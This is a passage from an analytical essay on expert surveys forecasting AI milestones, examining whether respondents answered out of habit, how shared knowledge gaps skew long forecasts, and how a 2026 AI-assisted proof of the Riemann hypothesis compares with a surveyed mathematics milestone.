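Poker fits poorly in the opposite direction. Its median forecast wait rose from three years to five, so a respondent who repeated the usual answer would have been closer to the truth. But the 2016 figure may come from only about a dozen people, so the rise could be due to chance.

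Grace and colleagues report in their 2025 paper that respondents gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. This is weaker support for the habit than it may seem, because a date counts as later even if it moved by only one year while the wait fell by half.

The paper refers to "the 18 tasks asked in 2016" without explaining the number, although that survey had 32 tasks. The choice of 18 doesn't seem to have affected the result much. In Alexander's table, 27 of 32 dates (84%) moved later, compared with 83% in the paper.

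The best test would follow the same people over time. About 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. If those who forecast the same task in both surveys gave the same number of years each time, this would be good evidence that they answered out of habit. There are too few of them to study any one task, but pooling their answers across tasks might provide enough data.

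### What follows for longer forecasts

If respondents could forecast that a result was years away when it was already public, their forecasts for the distant future deserve some suspicion. Alexander shares this suspicion but doesn't dismiss the forecasts. He points out that respondents predicted the order in which AI would master tasks slightly better than chance, and he doubts that most readers' own guesses would be better. In 2023 he estimated, based on several kinds of forecast, that AI able to do anything humans can do would arrive in 10 to 40 years.

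Grace makes a similar case in the AI Impacts FAQ. She lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's weaknesses and says readers should treat the answers as rough estimates. But she argues that nobody can avoid guessing, because a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology relies on some view of the future, even if it never states that view. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses.

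Grace and colleagues also note that an average of many poor predictions can be quite accurate. This happens when people's errors fall in different directions and cancel out. When a task has already been achieved, every error is in the same direction, because respondents can't forecast a date before the survey. Surveying more people with the same gap in their knowledge therefore wouldn't have corrected the poker forecast.

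Long forecasts could have a shared error too if many researchers miss recent results. Suppose AI started from zero ten years ago, gains one point a year, and will reach human level at 30 points. It now has ten points, so the true wait is 20 years. Someone who has missed the last three years of results thinks AI has gained only seven points in ten years. They would put its speed at 0.7 points a year and expect a wait of:

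(30 − 7) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 33 years

In the example, the person's forecast is 13 years too late because they missed three years of results and so underestimate both AI's current level and its speed of progress. The forecast for human-level AI also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT had made recent progress hard to miss. The numbers match by coincidence, but respondents before ChatGPT may have underestimated AI's level and speed for the same reason.

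Researchers' views of their own areas slightly support this idea. In the 2023 survey, some respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for human-level AI in general. People presumably know their own area best. But the gap doesn't prove that they underestimate progress in other areas, since AI can't outperform people at every task until it has mastered the hardest ones.

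People who followed AI research closely changed their forecasts sooner. On Metaculus, a website that scores users' predictions for accuracy, the expected date for one version of general AI became much earlier around April 2022, when Google published a paper on its language model PaLM. That summer, ESPAI respondents gave almost the same date for human-level AI as in 2016. But following the news closely doesn't guarantee accuracy. Alexander notes that Metaculus users had already cut about 20 years from their forecast after GPT-3 and then added 15 back for almost no reason.

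One of ESPAI's longest forecasts already looks far too late. A task added in 2023 is for AI to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The aggregate forecast in the Grace and colleagues preprint was 27 years, or about 2050, the longest for any of the 39 tasks.

On 20 November 2026, just over three years after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day, using several checking programs.

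The proof doesn't meet the milestone as written, because Alpöge contributed to it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

But the milestone only requires that solving any one problem on the list be feasible. OpenAI had also released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. After two such results in three months, a leading lab could very probably get AI to solve some long-standing problem without human guidance within a year, which would make the milestone feasible about 24 years before the forecast date.

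The 27-year figure marks only an even chance of a solution, so respondents hadn't ruled out an early one. Their aggregate forecast gave human-level AI a 10% chance within four years and a 50% chance within 24. A curve of the same shape for the mathematics task would reach 10% after four or five years, so a solution by 2026 would be unlikely but not extraordinary. The error also differs from the one about poker, because no AI system had come close to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2023. A respondent who knew every published result could still have answered 27 years.
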